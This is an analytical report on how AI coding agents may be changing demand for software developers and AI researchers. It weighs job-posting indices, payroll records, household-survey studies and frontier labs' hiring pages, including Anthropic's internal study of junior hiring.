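Borri and colleagues sorted the companies into four equal groups by exposure. Nine months after the release, average postings were up by about 7.1 percent in the least exposed group and down by about 1.3 percent in the most exposed. Most of that gap came from growth at companies with little exposure, so the nine-month result is better described as slower growth at exposed companies than as job cuts. At six months, however, postings in the most exposed group were down by about 6 percent.

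Senior roles supplied most of the growth on Indeed, and at listed companies agentic exposure reduced other jobs but not senior ones.

### Cheaper software and the demand for developers

Whether AI raises or lowers the demand for developers depends on how much more software customers buy when its price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

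Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of software by 30 percent, and competition forces the price down by 30 percent as well. If the elasticity stays constant, the calculation is short:

- Labour per unit is multiplied by 0.7.
- The price is multiplied by 0.7, so sales are multiplied by 0.7^(−e).
- Total labour is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e).

| Elasticity (e) | Software sold | Developers needed |
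|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | No change |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

AI does the same amount of work in every row. Only the customers' response differs, and it determines whether demand for developers falls by a sixth or rises by a fifth.

The price of software may fall by less than the labour needed to produce it. Firms have other costs, and one with few competitors can keep the savings as profit. If the price drops by only 15 percent, an elasticity of 1.5 is no longer enough to keep employment level. Sales rise by 28 percent, and the number of developers needed falls by 11 percent (0.7 × 0.85^(−1.5) = 0.89). The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to prevent that fall.

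Many developers write software that their employer never sells. For a bank's internal systems, the relevant price is what a project costs the bank. Most large organisations have a list of projects that weren't worth the money, and some become worthwhile when the cost falls. Because this software has no market price from which to estimate the elasticity of demand, there is reason to be cautious about any single estimate of it.

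Evidence from firms suggests that the response can be large. Borri and colleagues report that Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2026) found that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that growth at the firms adopting it and workers moving to other tasks offset much of the effect on employment.

Growth at one firm doesn't necessarily mean the occupation is growing, however. A firm that cuts its price attracts both new customers and its rivals' customers, so its sales respond more strongly than total sales in the market. If an adopter gains 100 customers and 80 of them come from competitors, the competitors will need fewer developers. Adding up the adopters' growth without subtracting their rivals' losses would make AI look better for employment than it is.

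Timing could explain why adopting firms grew in one study while exposed companies advertised fewer jobs in the other. Borri and colleagues follow companies for at most nine months. A company can stop hiring within weeks of deciding that agents will do the work, but finding new customers for cheaper products takes longer.

### How much work is AI doing?

A 20 percent rise in demand for developers could mean that AI is doing nearly a third of their former work and customers have responded by buying much more software, as in the last row of the table. It could also mean that AI is doing none of their work and customers want 20 percent more software. Postings would look the same in both cases, but the amount of software sold would rise 71 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second. Estimating how much work AI is doing therefore requires a measure of output as well as postings.

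Finished products, and how much people use them, are a better measure for this calculation than the amount of code developers produce. Code is easy to count, but agents can write a lot of it that no customer ever uses. If code tripled while the number of finished products barely changed, the bottleneck would probably be review, testing or deciding what to build, and firms might want more people for that work.

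Postings can also rise while the number of developers falls. For example, a firm with 200 developers might lose 30 in a year, advertise 20 replacements and shrink to 190. If 28 leave the next year and it advertises 23 replacements, its postings rise 15 percent, the same as Indeed's software postings since Claude Code's launch. But the firm is still shrinking, though more slowly, and now has 185 developers. Postings can therefore recover while AI's share of the work is still growing.

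A recovery in job postings also doesn't make a later fall less likely. Suppose a unit of software initially costs $1, all of it for labour, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5. Early agents cut the labour to $0.70 and cost $0.05 to run, so the price falls to $0.75, customers buy 54 percent more software, and demand for developers rises by 8 percent. Later agents cut the labour to $0.10 but cost $0.20 to run. At a price of $0.30, customers buy about six times as much software as they did at the start, but firms need 39 percent fewer developers than they did then. Employers would advertise more jobs in the early stage and far fewer in the later one, even though agents were taking over more of the work throughout.

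## Checking postings against payrolls and official statistics

If software postings are an early signal, they should change before the number of people in software jobs does. One source for that number is ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. It records each worker's age and, in most cases, job title. Another source is the government's monthly household survey. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) used the survey to follow "coders", a group of occupations for which programming is an important skill. The group includes software developers, database administrators and web developers, and makes up 3.7 percent of US employment.

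### Did postings turn first?

| Data | What happened | When | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed software index | Peaked | Late February 2022 | July 2022 at the latest |
| Household survey, coders | Growth slowed from about 5 percent a year to 1 percent | Between June and November 2022 | March 2026 |
| ADP payrolls, young software developers | Began to fall | About November 2022 | August 2025 |
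| ADP payrolls, all software developers | Lower than six years earlier | January 2024 | 2024 |
| Household survey, coders relative to their industries | Fell clearly behind | Mid-2024 | March 2026 |
| Indeed software index | Stopped falling, at about 63 | February to April 2025 | Within about a week |
| ADP payrolls, workers aged 22–25 in AI-exposed jobs | Still falling behind | June 2026 | August 2026 |

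The date for young developers comes from Iscenko and Curto Millet, who also report that almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ADP Research made the six-year comparison. The date for coders is uncertain. Crane and Soto assumed that growth changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but a statistical test for the date of the change gave June. They suspect the test combined the end of the pandemic with a later change.

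On these dates, postings peaked about nine months before the employment of young developers did. But postings would peak first even if employers changed their advertising and their hiring on the same day. Suppose a firm with 100 developers publishes 12 postings in one quarter, then 10, 8, 6 and 4. Each posting is filled immediately, and six developers leave every quarter. Quarter-end headcount is then 106, 110, 112, 112 and 110. Postings therefore peak in the first quarter and headcount in the third. Headcount growth slows in the second quarter, when postings first fall, so comparing postings with growth is fairer. On that comparison, postings for coders led by somewhere between four and nine months.

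Postings had a much bigger lead in publication date. By July 2022, Indeed Hiring Lab was reporting a fall in postings, while the payroll evidence on young developers came out three years later. ADP had the payroll records all along, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now publishes updated figures from them every month, with a separate chart for software developers by age, so postings may be only a few weeks ahead next time.

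The mid-2024 change is a bigger problem for anyone relying on postings. Crane and Soto find that date plausible for an AI effect, because firms would have needed time to see what the models could do. But they also note that Indeed's software openings were mostly flat from 2024. If AI caused the change, the index showed no new sign of it. Postings had already fallen, probably for other reasons, and headcount can keep falling while postings stay low but steady.

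### Testing for a lead

Comparing dates by eye is unreliable when there has been only one boom and one bust. A better test is whether past postings improve a forecast of employment. The usual equation is

gₜ = a + b₁gₜ₋₁ + b₂gₜ₋₂ + b₃gₜ₋₃ + c₁pₜ₋₁ + c₂pₜ₋₂ + c₃pₜ₋₃ + eₜ,

where gₜ is the growth of software employment in month t, pₜ is the growth of software postings and eₜ is the error. The b terms capture whatever a forecaster could predict from employment alone. If the c terms are all zero, postings add nothing.

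Extra variables always improve the fit to old data, so the test has to use months that the equation hasn't seen:

1. Estimate the equation on data up to December 2023 and forecast January 2024.
2. Add the real figure for January, estimate again and forecast February. Continue to the latest month.
3. Repeat the exercise without postings.
4. Compare the typical errors.

If forecasts miss by 0.50 percentage points without postings and by 0.40 with them, postings have cut the error by a fifth. An error of 0.52 with postings would mean they had made the forecasts worse. Adding postings for all occupations to the equation would help test whether software postings improve forecasts only because they follow the wider economy. If so, they would be a poor guide to anything specific to software.

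A fair test of whether postings predict employment uses the figures people had at the time, because later revisions can include information that wasn't yet available. ALFRED's releases of the Indeed data start on 17 February 2023, so they don't include the figures people saw during the 2022 peak. The monthly household survey is also too small to measure developer employment precisely. Software developers make up about 1.4 percent of US workers, so if each of the survey's 60,000 households had one worker, it would reach about 800 developers. Sampling error alone would typically move that count by 3 or 4 percent, far more than employment is likely to change in a month. Postings could therefore predict employment very well and still fail the test, so it would be better to compare them with payroll records.

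The earlier comparisons by Indeed Hiring Lab and by Cajner and Ratner tested whether postings and official vacancies move together. Neither tested whether software postings improve forecasts of software employment, which is a harder test to pass. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe the fall in young workers' employment as a delayed result of the fall in postings, but they infer this from the timing of the two declines.

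### Young workers in ADP's payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their study of ADP's records in August 2026. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and track employment in each group by age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

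By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The headline estimates in earlier versions of the study, 13 and then 16 percent, were adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19 percent figure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to modeling choices. This is a weakness because that adjustment is the main protection against mistaking a firm-wide hiring freeze for an effect of AI.

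The gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs comes from hiring. Since 2022, departures have fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, but hiring rates have diverged. This supports using postings, since an employer that shrinks by not hiring will probably also advertise less.

Employment of young workers also fell most in occupations where people use Claude to hand over whole tasks. Each standard deviation increase in this automated use was associated with a fall of about 10 percent, while working through tasks with Claude had no clear effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that how this pattern varies with age is their most direct evidence on how AI might be involved.

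The pattern also holds without computer occupations, so the 19 percent isn't specific to software. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, updated in October 2026, shows large declines in employment since ChatGPT's release for software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for older developers.

### Criticisms of the payroll study

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the youngest age group would shrink in any hiring slump, because only new hires can replace workers who turn 26, whereas younger colleagues age into the older groups. In their example, an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stops hiring for a year and lays nobody off. The number aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, while the other age groups stay level. A freeze on all hiring could therefore look like a cut aimed at beginners.

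Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the rate at which workers age out of the group hasn't changed much, but the objection holds even if that rate is constant. Their better reply is that a similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires.

Ageing also makes the widening gap harder to interpret. A firm that takes on 100 people aged 22 every year, and keeps them all, has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts its intake to 80 and leaves it there, it has 380 after one year, then 360, 340 and 320. A single cut therefore widens the gap for four years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the widening up to mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked, as evidence against a temporary slump. The widening does suggest that hiring stayed low, but it could have happened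 without AI's effect growing. If the gap keeps widening through 2027, a single cut in 2022 or 2023 won't fully explain it.

Part of the fall reversed an earlier rise. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, but the earlier rise doesn't explain the remaining 17.

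Differences in education could supply part of it. In the sample that goes back to 2018, adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap from 18 points to 9, and adding interest rates and remote work brings it to 8. (The estimate of about 5 percent given earlier comes from the sample that starts in 2021.)

ADP's clients aren't typical employers either. The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a gap for young workers of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance, while ADP's records show 13.2 points. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, so it matters less for software. A bigger problem for software is that tracking a fixed set of firms leaves out new startups, which could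 be hiring some of the young developers that established firms no longer want.

### Evidence from the household survey

In March 2026, Anthropic used the household survey to compare unemployment among workers in the quarter of jobs with the highest observed exposure to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent of workers whose jobs had none. Unemployment in the exposed group had risen slightly relative to the unexposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Anthropic estimates that it could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point.

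Unemployment among developers could rise sharply without producing a difference that large. Developers are 1.4 percent of workers, so they make up only about one in 18 of the exposed quarter. Their unemployment rate would have to rise by about 18 points, from 3 percent to more than 20, to raise the whole group's rate by one point.

Unemployment figures can also miss graduates who never got a first job, because the survey lists no previous occupation for them. Anthropic therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. About 2 percent a month started one in an unexposed occupation, and that rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed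 no such fall.

Anthropic notes that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to study, and that surveys often record job changes wrongly. According to TechInformed, early copies of the study swapped the labels of the two groups in the chart of job starts, an error Anthropic corrected on 8 March.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an update in July. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. McCrory added that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year. Lichtenberg gives no new figure to replace the 14 percent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, although its chief executive, Dario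 Amodei, has predicted far larger losses than its economists have found.

Crane and Soto's study is closer to software. They tested whether coder employment was weak in itself or only because the industries that employ coders were weak. If 60 percent of coders work in an industry that grows by 5 percent, and 40 percent in one that doesn't grow, coder employment would grow by 3 percent if it kept pace with those industries. If it grows by only 1 percent, the missing 2 points are specific to coders. After ChatGPT's release, annual growth in coder employment relative to this benchmark was 3.2 points lower than before. Over three years, that means roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been, although the total was still growing.

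Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, partly because many of the people affected will have found other work. The least exposed occupations mostly showed no such slowdown, which suggests that the method doesn't simply produce a slowdown in every occupation. But like the Dallas Fed's comparison within industries, the method might not distinguish an effect of AI from a correction after companies over-hired developers in particular. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates stopped being statistically significant.

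The household survey and the payroll records show opposite employment trends. ADP Research found fewer developers in January 2024 than in January 2018. In the survey, coder employment grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT, enough to raise it by about a quarter between those dates. The two can both be right, because coders are a broader group than software developers and ADP's data cover only its own clients. Even so, postings might appear to predict one series but not the other.

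### Why postings and hires come apart

The link between postings and headcount is

change in headcount = postings × hires per posting + other hires + net moves from other jobs − departures.

Here is an invented firm whose postings rise by 15 percent while its number of developers starts to fall.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Postings | 100 | 115 |
| Hires per posting | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hires from postings | 80 | 69 |
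| Other hires | 20 | 15 |
| Net moves from other jobs in the firm | 0 | −4 |
| Departures | 90 | 85 |
| Change in headcount | +10 | −5 |

Ghost jobs and duplicate postings can both lower the number of hires per posting, and AI may now be adding to both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI leads employers to create more postings that they are less intent on filling. Taken at face value, Rachitsky's figures for engineers imply that hires per opening have fallen by 42 percent since January 2024 (0.83/1.44 = 0.58), but the openings are worldwide and the hires are only American, so the true fall could be much smaller.

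Lower turnover reduces postings without reducing headcount. If a firm with 1,000 developers loses 100 a year instead of 150, it needs a third fewer replacements to stay the same size. Departures fell at ADP's clients, so lower turnover probably explains some of the decline in postings.

Companies can also add developers without advertising by moving existing staff, as when a bank retrains 20 testers as developers. Payroll data can miss these moves too. ADP has no job title for about 30 percent of workers. Where they can, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill the gaps with the same worker's title from another month, so a tester who became a developer may still count as a tester.

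The best way to distinguish between these explanations is to follow postings, hires and departures at the same firms. Researchers can't currently do that with the ADP data, because the firms are anonymous and researchers can't match them to their postings. Revelio's data allow the match, but they measure employment from online profiles instead of payrolls.

### Reading the two together

| Postings | Payrolls | Likeliest readings | What to check next |
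|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Steady | Fewer people are leaving, or the cut in hiring is too recent to affect headcount | Departures |
| Down | Down at all ages | Employers want fewer developers because of a slump, offshoring or AI | Other jobs at the same firms, and how much software they produce |
| Down | Down for juniors only | A general hiring freeze combined with ageing, or AI doing junior work | Hires by age and experience |
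| Down | Up | Employers are recruiting through referrals, other websites or internal moves | A second source of postings |
| Steady | Down | Each posting leads to fewer hires, or more people are leaving | Hires per posting |
| Up | Down for juniors, up for seniors | Employers want more experience, or junior hiring has begun to recover but headcount hasn't | Junior hires |
| Up | Down at all ages | Ghost jobs and copies have increased, or firms are replacing only some of those who leave | Hires per posting and departures |
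| Up | Up | Demand for software is growing faster than AI is taking over the work | Software produced per developer |

Recent American software work most closely fits the pattern of rising postings, falling junior employment and growing senior employment. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) compares the rise of almost 15 percent in Indeed's software postings with a fall of nearly 20 percent since 2024 in the employment of developers aged 22 to 25, a figure from Stanford's *AI Index*. The two periods don't match exactly, but the pattern agrees with the ADP dashboard and with the large share of new postings for senior roles.

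The number of developers aged 22 to 25 reflects about four years of hiring, so it could keep falling after junior hiring starts to recover. A firm that cuts its yearly intake from 100 to 80 has 340 workers in that age group after three years. If it then raises its intake to 90, the total still drops to 330 because the last group of 100 turns 26. Employers may therefore seem to want more developers but fewer beginners when junior hiring is already recovering. The number of juniors hired each month is the better figure to compare with postings.

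## Tracking AI research jobs and the hiring pages of frontier labs

US employers have about 1.7 million software developers on their payrolls, so even imperfect postings data can reveal a large change in demand for them. AI researchers are a much smaller group. The nearest official occupation, computer and information research scientists, has a labour force of only 31,000 and covers every kind of computing research, from databases to cryptography. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that Anthropic had 4,747 staff in June 2026, including sales, law and finance. National data therefore reveal little about AI researchers, and the labs' own hiring pages are a better source.

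### Why broad datasets miss AI researchers

Job titles are the first obstacle to tracking AI research jobs. In 2025, Anthropic's *Join the team* said that the boundary between research and engineering in machine learning had "dissolved", and that everyone hired for either had the title "Member of Technical Staff". A program that assigns occupations by title can't distinguish the staff who design experiments from those who maintain servers.

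Counting only postings that require a PhD or machine learning experience could also miss many jobs central to AI development. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning, and about half have PhDs.

Labs also fill research jobs without advertising them, by approaching people directly or buying the companies they work for. Suppose a lab hires 60 researchers in one year, all through advertisements. If it buys a startup with 30 researchers the next year and hires another 30 through advertisements, its research postings may halve even though it has again added 60 researchers.

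A single advertisement can also cover many openings. Anthropic's Fellows Program funds and mentors people who want to work on AI research and engineering. Anthropic advertises it for successive cohorts and accepts applications on a rolling basis. A copy of the advertisement appears on an investor's job board. The programme is open to people "regardless of previous experience", so beginners may be able to enter research through it even when the lab lists few junior jobs.

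Broad data show more about jobs that mention AI, but these are not the same group as AI research jobs. Westby and colleagues found a fall in software postings that asked for AI skills, while jobs with AI in the title later grew on Indeed. Either group could include both a researcher who trains new models and a developer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website, so neither trend is good evidence about demand for researchers.

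### Separating research from other AI jobs

It is better to sort the jobs by what the work improves. The table sorts some typical titles this way, including several from the April 2026 openings on Anthropic's *Join our team* page.

| Group | What the work improves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Future models, through experiments | Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team |
| Research engineering | The tools and computing systems that experiments need | Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools |
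| Product engineering | Products that customers use | Software engineer for a coding agent |
| Deployment | One customer's use of existing models | Forward Deployed Engineer |
| Other | The running of the company | Communications Manager, Research |

A search for the word "research" would count the communications manager and miss a "TPU Kernel Engineer", another job on Anthropic's list. That engineer writes low-level code for Google's AI chips. The code might make experiments faster or make finished models cheaper to run for customers, so classifying the job requires reading the full advertisement.

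AI research automation covers both research and research engineering, but counting job postings for each separately is more informative. A lab could need fewer people to build its research tools while wanting more people to choose experiments, and a combined count would hide that change.

Deployment jobs need their own group because they are easily mistaken for software development jobs in a broad dataset. They usually require programming, and their ads often mention AI. But if a lab hires 50 people to help banks use its chatbot, that is evidence of strong sales and only weak evidence of how many people the lab needs to build the next model.

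### What the labs advertised in March 2026

Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. They wrote the article, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
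| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies. It includes jobs helping customers adopt AI, and these jobs accounted for 6 points of the increase at each company. Denain and Hutcheson take the growth in these jobs as a sign that customers struggle to make full use of the products.

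The article gives research's share of openings for only one date, so the table can't establish that the labs are retreating from research. If research openings had stayed a constant share of Anthropic's jobs outside sales, the growth in the share of sales jobs would by itself have lowered research from about 14 percent of all openings to 12. At OpenAI, research would have fallen from 8 percent to 7 under the same assumption.

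There are few research openings. OpenAI's 21 chip design jobs were 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all and about 50 in research. Westby and colleagues' sample contained roughly 24,000 American software postings a month, so OpenAI could have withdrawn all its research postings without visibly changing a count of that size.

The share of openings that are research jobs isn't comparable between Google DeepMind and the other labs, because Google's existing sales staff sell its Gemini models. If two labs each advertise 100 research jobs, and only one also advertises 200 sales jobs, research makes up a much smaller share of that lab's openings. A better comparison would leave out sales jobs at every lab, or use the number of research jobs.

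The postings contain clues about what the labs are working on. Anthropic wanted people to build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on during training. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training methods in which models learn from simulators or by playing against themselves. OpenAI also had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven in robotics, while DeepMind had nine in robotics and two for smart glasses. A lab's engineering openings can therefore grow because it has started making hardware, even if AI has reduced how many engineers it needs per model.

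xAI advertised 27 jobs in human data, which suggests that it employs its own staff to label training examples. The other labs tend to buy that work from outside companies or to hire for it less visibly. If xAI switched to contractors, its openings would fall without AI taking over any of the work.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that openings show the jobs a company wants to fill, not the staff it already has. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer could lead to ten hires, one or none. They also found it hard to tell from a posting whether the new hire would extend an existing product or build a new one, since many engineers work on systems that several products share. They consider postings most informative when they reveal a new project. That makes postings less useful for measuring automation, which would mostly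 affect work the lab already does.

### When a share falls and the count rises

Here is an invented lab whose research openings grow more slowly than its other openings.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All openings | 200 | 450 |
| Research openings | 40 | 54 |
| Research share | 20% | 12% |

Research's share of the lab's job postings has fallen by two-fifths, even though the lab is advertising 35 percent more research jobs. The share fell because the lab hired a sales force, but someone who saw only the shares might conclude that AI had started to replace the researchers.

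Revelio Labs counted 954 active postings at Anthropic in 2026, 94.9 percent more than in 2025. If the openings that Denain and Hutcheson sorted grew at the same rate, research must have made up more than about 23 percent of them a year earlier for the number of research openings to have fallen. This is a rough check because the two sources may count postings differently.

The count also has a weakness, because it includes every opening still advertised, no matter when it was posted. The hypothetical lab's research openings could have risen from 40 to 54 just because its advertisements stayed up longer.

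The size of the existing research team matters too. If the lab had 200 researchers in the first year and 600 in the second, its openings would have fallen from 20 percent of the team to 9 percent. The lab would still be trying to grow, but much more slowly relative to its size.

### Experience requirements at Chinese and American labs

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a similar study of Chinese companies, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). It covered DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It compared the kinds of research the companies were recruiting for, but did not count research jobs separately. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on language models and products built on them. ByteDance and Alibaba also recruited for robotics and wearable devices, and Z.ai had two robotics jobs in a unit that explores newer ideas.

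The Chinese and American labs differed most in the experience they asked for. In technical postings, the American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years, compared with 1.6 years at the Chinese labs. The American figure is close to the 5.64 years that Westby and colleagues found in ordinary US software postings in 2023, so frontier labs don't seem to require unusually long experience.

Almost half of the gap depends on how Wu and colleagues treated postings that gave no number. Among those that gave one, the average experience required was 5.5 years in the United States and 3.4 in China. The Chinese average falls from 3.4 to 1.6 only if just over half of the postings are counted as requiring no experience. The article's notes conflict on which postings are counted this way. According to one note, every posting without a stated requirement counts as zero, but according to another, only advertisements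 aimed at students and recent graduates do, and the other blanks are excluded.

The remaining gap of about two years has plausible causes besides AI. The Chinese government presses universities to find jobs for their graduates through campus recruitment, and nearly 20 percent of the Chinese labs' engineering openings were campus postings. ByteDance has a programme for students and recent graduates, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company hires for ability instead of experience. A low requirement therefore doesn't mean a lab uses coding agents less. A rise in the same lab's requirement over time would be more informative, provided its recruitment policy stayed the same.

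Wu and colleagues' data also include DeepSeek, which had 47 openings, only one of them in sales. Research jobs could make up a much larger share of its openings than of Anthropic's even if DeepSeek wanted far fewer researchers.

### Hiring and automation inside Anthropic

By mid-2026, AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to the article *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code*. Anthropic's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code per quarter as two years earlier. The 80 percent share doesn't mean that AI has taken over 80 percent of the work people were doing. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines now ships 800, and AI writes at least 640 of those, the engineer could still be writing up to 160. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's engineers type more code than they used to, though, and the two figures may not measure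 quite the same thing.

Hiring records are a more direct source. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring was for junior positions. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports from the study that juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff between early 2025 and mid-2026. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), junior roles made up 6 percent of technical postings by the end of that period.

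The three shares are in the order one would expect if employers changed their advertising first, but headcount includes people who joined years ago, so its junior share would fall more slowly even if Anthropic had changed its postings and hiring on the same day. The dates are better evidence of the order. Junior postings fell especially sharply from December 2025, staff in the main technical teams began to talk about needing fewer juniors in January 2026, and by April the engineering and research teams had given junior hiring a lower priority. Someone who saved the hiring page every week could probably have seen the change months before Anthropic published its study in October.

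These figures are all shares, and Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Technical staff fell from 61 to 56 percent of the total because sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, but the company still hired more technical people than before. If it had grown from 1,000 employees to 3,000, the shares above would mean that its technical staff went from 610 to 1,680 and its junior technical staff from about 128 to 235. The number of juniors would have risen by more than 80 percent even as their share of technical staff fell by a third.

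The number of junior hires may not have fallen either. If Anthropic hired 100 technical people in one period and 300 in a later one, a drop in the junior share from 27 percent to 9 percent would still mean 27 junior hires in each period. The study is good evidence that the company's growth has favoured experienced people, but the shares alone can't show that it hires fewer beginners than before.

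Promotions probably explain part of the fall in the junior share of staff. In the same example, juniors account for only about 10 percent of the increase in technical staff. But their share of hires started at 27 percent and reached 9 percent only towards the end of the period, so unless nearly all the hiring came late, they must have averaged more than 10 percent of hires. Some of those juniors would have been promoted and no longer counted as junior.

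### Did AI cause the change?

In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's managers, about a third of those in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less at least partly because of AI. The higher figure for machine learning is notable because those teams are closer to AI research. Most managers also said AI had led them to look for different skills.

Comparisons within the company support them. Park reports that in non-technical departments, juniors still made up 26 percent of hires and 25 percent of staff, and these shares changed little over the period. A general preference for experienced people would have affected those departments too. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 also reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that junior staff grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work.

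Neither comparison rules out a change in who was applying. Anthropic became much larger and better known during this period, and its revenue grew quickly. If that attracted experienced engineers in particular, managers might have chosen them over beginners for reasons unrelated to AI. The study could test this by reporting how many experienced people applied for each technical job and how many of them accepted an offer.

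AI may also have reduced junior hiring without doing juniors' work. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that people were asking Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and some reported fewer chances for mentoring. Teams that mentor less may prefer to hire people who need less mentoring.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, when the company might soon list on the stock market. Investors may welcome evidence that its agents save labour. Anthropic published summary figures but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it defined a junior or whether another definition would change the result.

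The figures on agents' working hours are harder to interpret than the hiring figures. In August 2026, agents directed by employees logged six hours for every hour of human work, and 19 for every hour in the research organisation. Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of all agents, including several working at once for the same person, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. They excluded waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that shorter ones still count. If an agent takes an hour to do something a researcher could do in five minutes, the full hour is counted. The ratio shows that researchers use agents heavily, but not how many researchers the agents could replace.

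A more careful part of the study compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet adopted them. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison controlled for each person's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose after adoption, and the code agents wrote was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code the same people wrote by hand. Wilmers and colleagues point out that adoption wasn't random. An engineer about to start a large coding project has a good reason to begin using an agent that month, and would have produced more code anyway.

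People still had to supervise the agents' work even as output rose. Interactive agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for someone to respond. This fits a preference for senior staff, since an experienced engineer can probably judge an agent's work faster than a beginner. It also fits continued growth in technical hiring, since labs may want more people to respond to the agents.

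Denain and Hutcheson's article gives job openings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but no figures on hires or staff by seniority, so it can't show whether either lab has shifted towards experienced people as Anthropic has. Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and they described reduced hiring but few layoffs. If other labs also reduce hiring with few layoffs, the change should appear in their postings before it appears in their headcounts.

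### Keeping a record of lab postings

A hiring page shows only current openings, so anyone tracking changes has to save copies of it over time. The following procedure would work for a handful of labs.

1. **Save every posting once a week, on the same day.** Keep the full text, the web address, any reference number and the date. An advertisement that stays up for ten days has only about a one in three chance of appearing in a monthly copy, but a weekly copy will always catch it. Use the lab's own page, because job boards may carry old copies.

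2. **Count each job once.** Anthropic lists some software jobs in San Francisco, New York and Seattle at the same time. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by dividing such a posting equally among its cities, so a job in three cities adds a third to each and one to the total.

3. **Write down the rules for sorting jobs before looking at the trend.** The five groups above would do as a start. Two people should sort the same sample of 100 postings without consulting each other. If they disagree on 15, a move of a few points in the research share could come from the sorting. When the rules change, apply the new ones to all the saved postings, so that a new job title doesn't look like a new kind of work.

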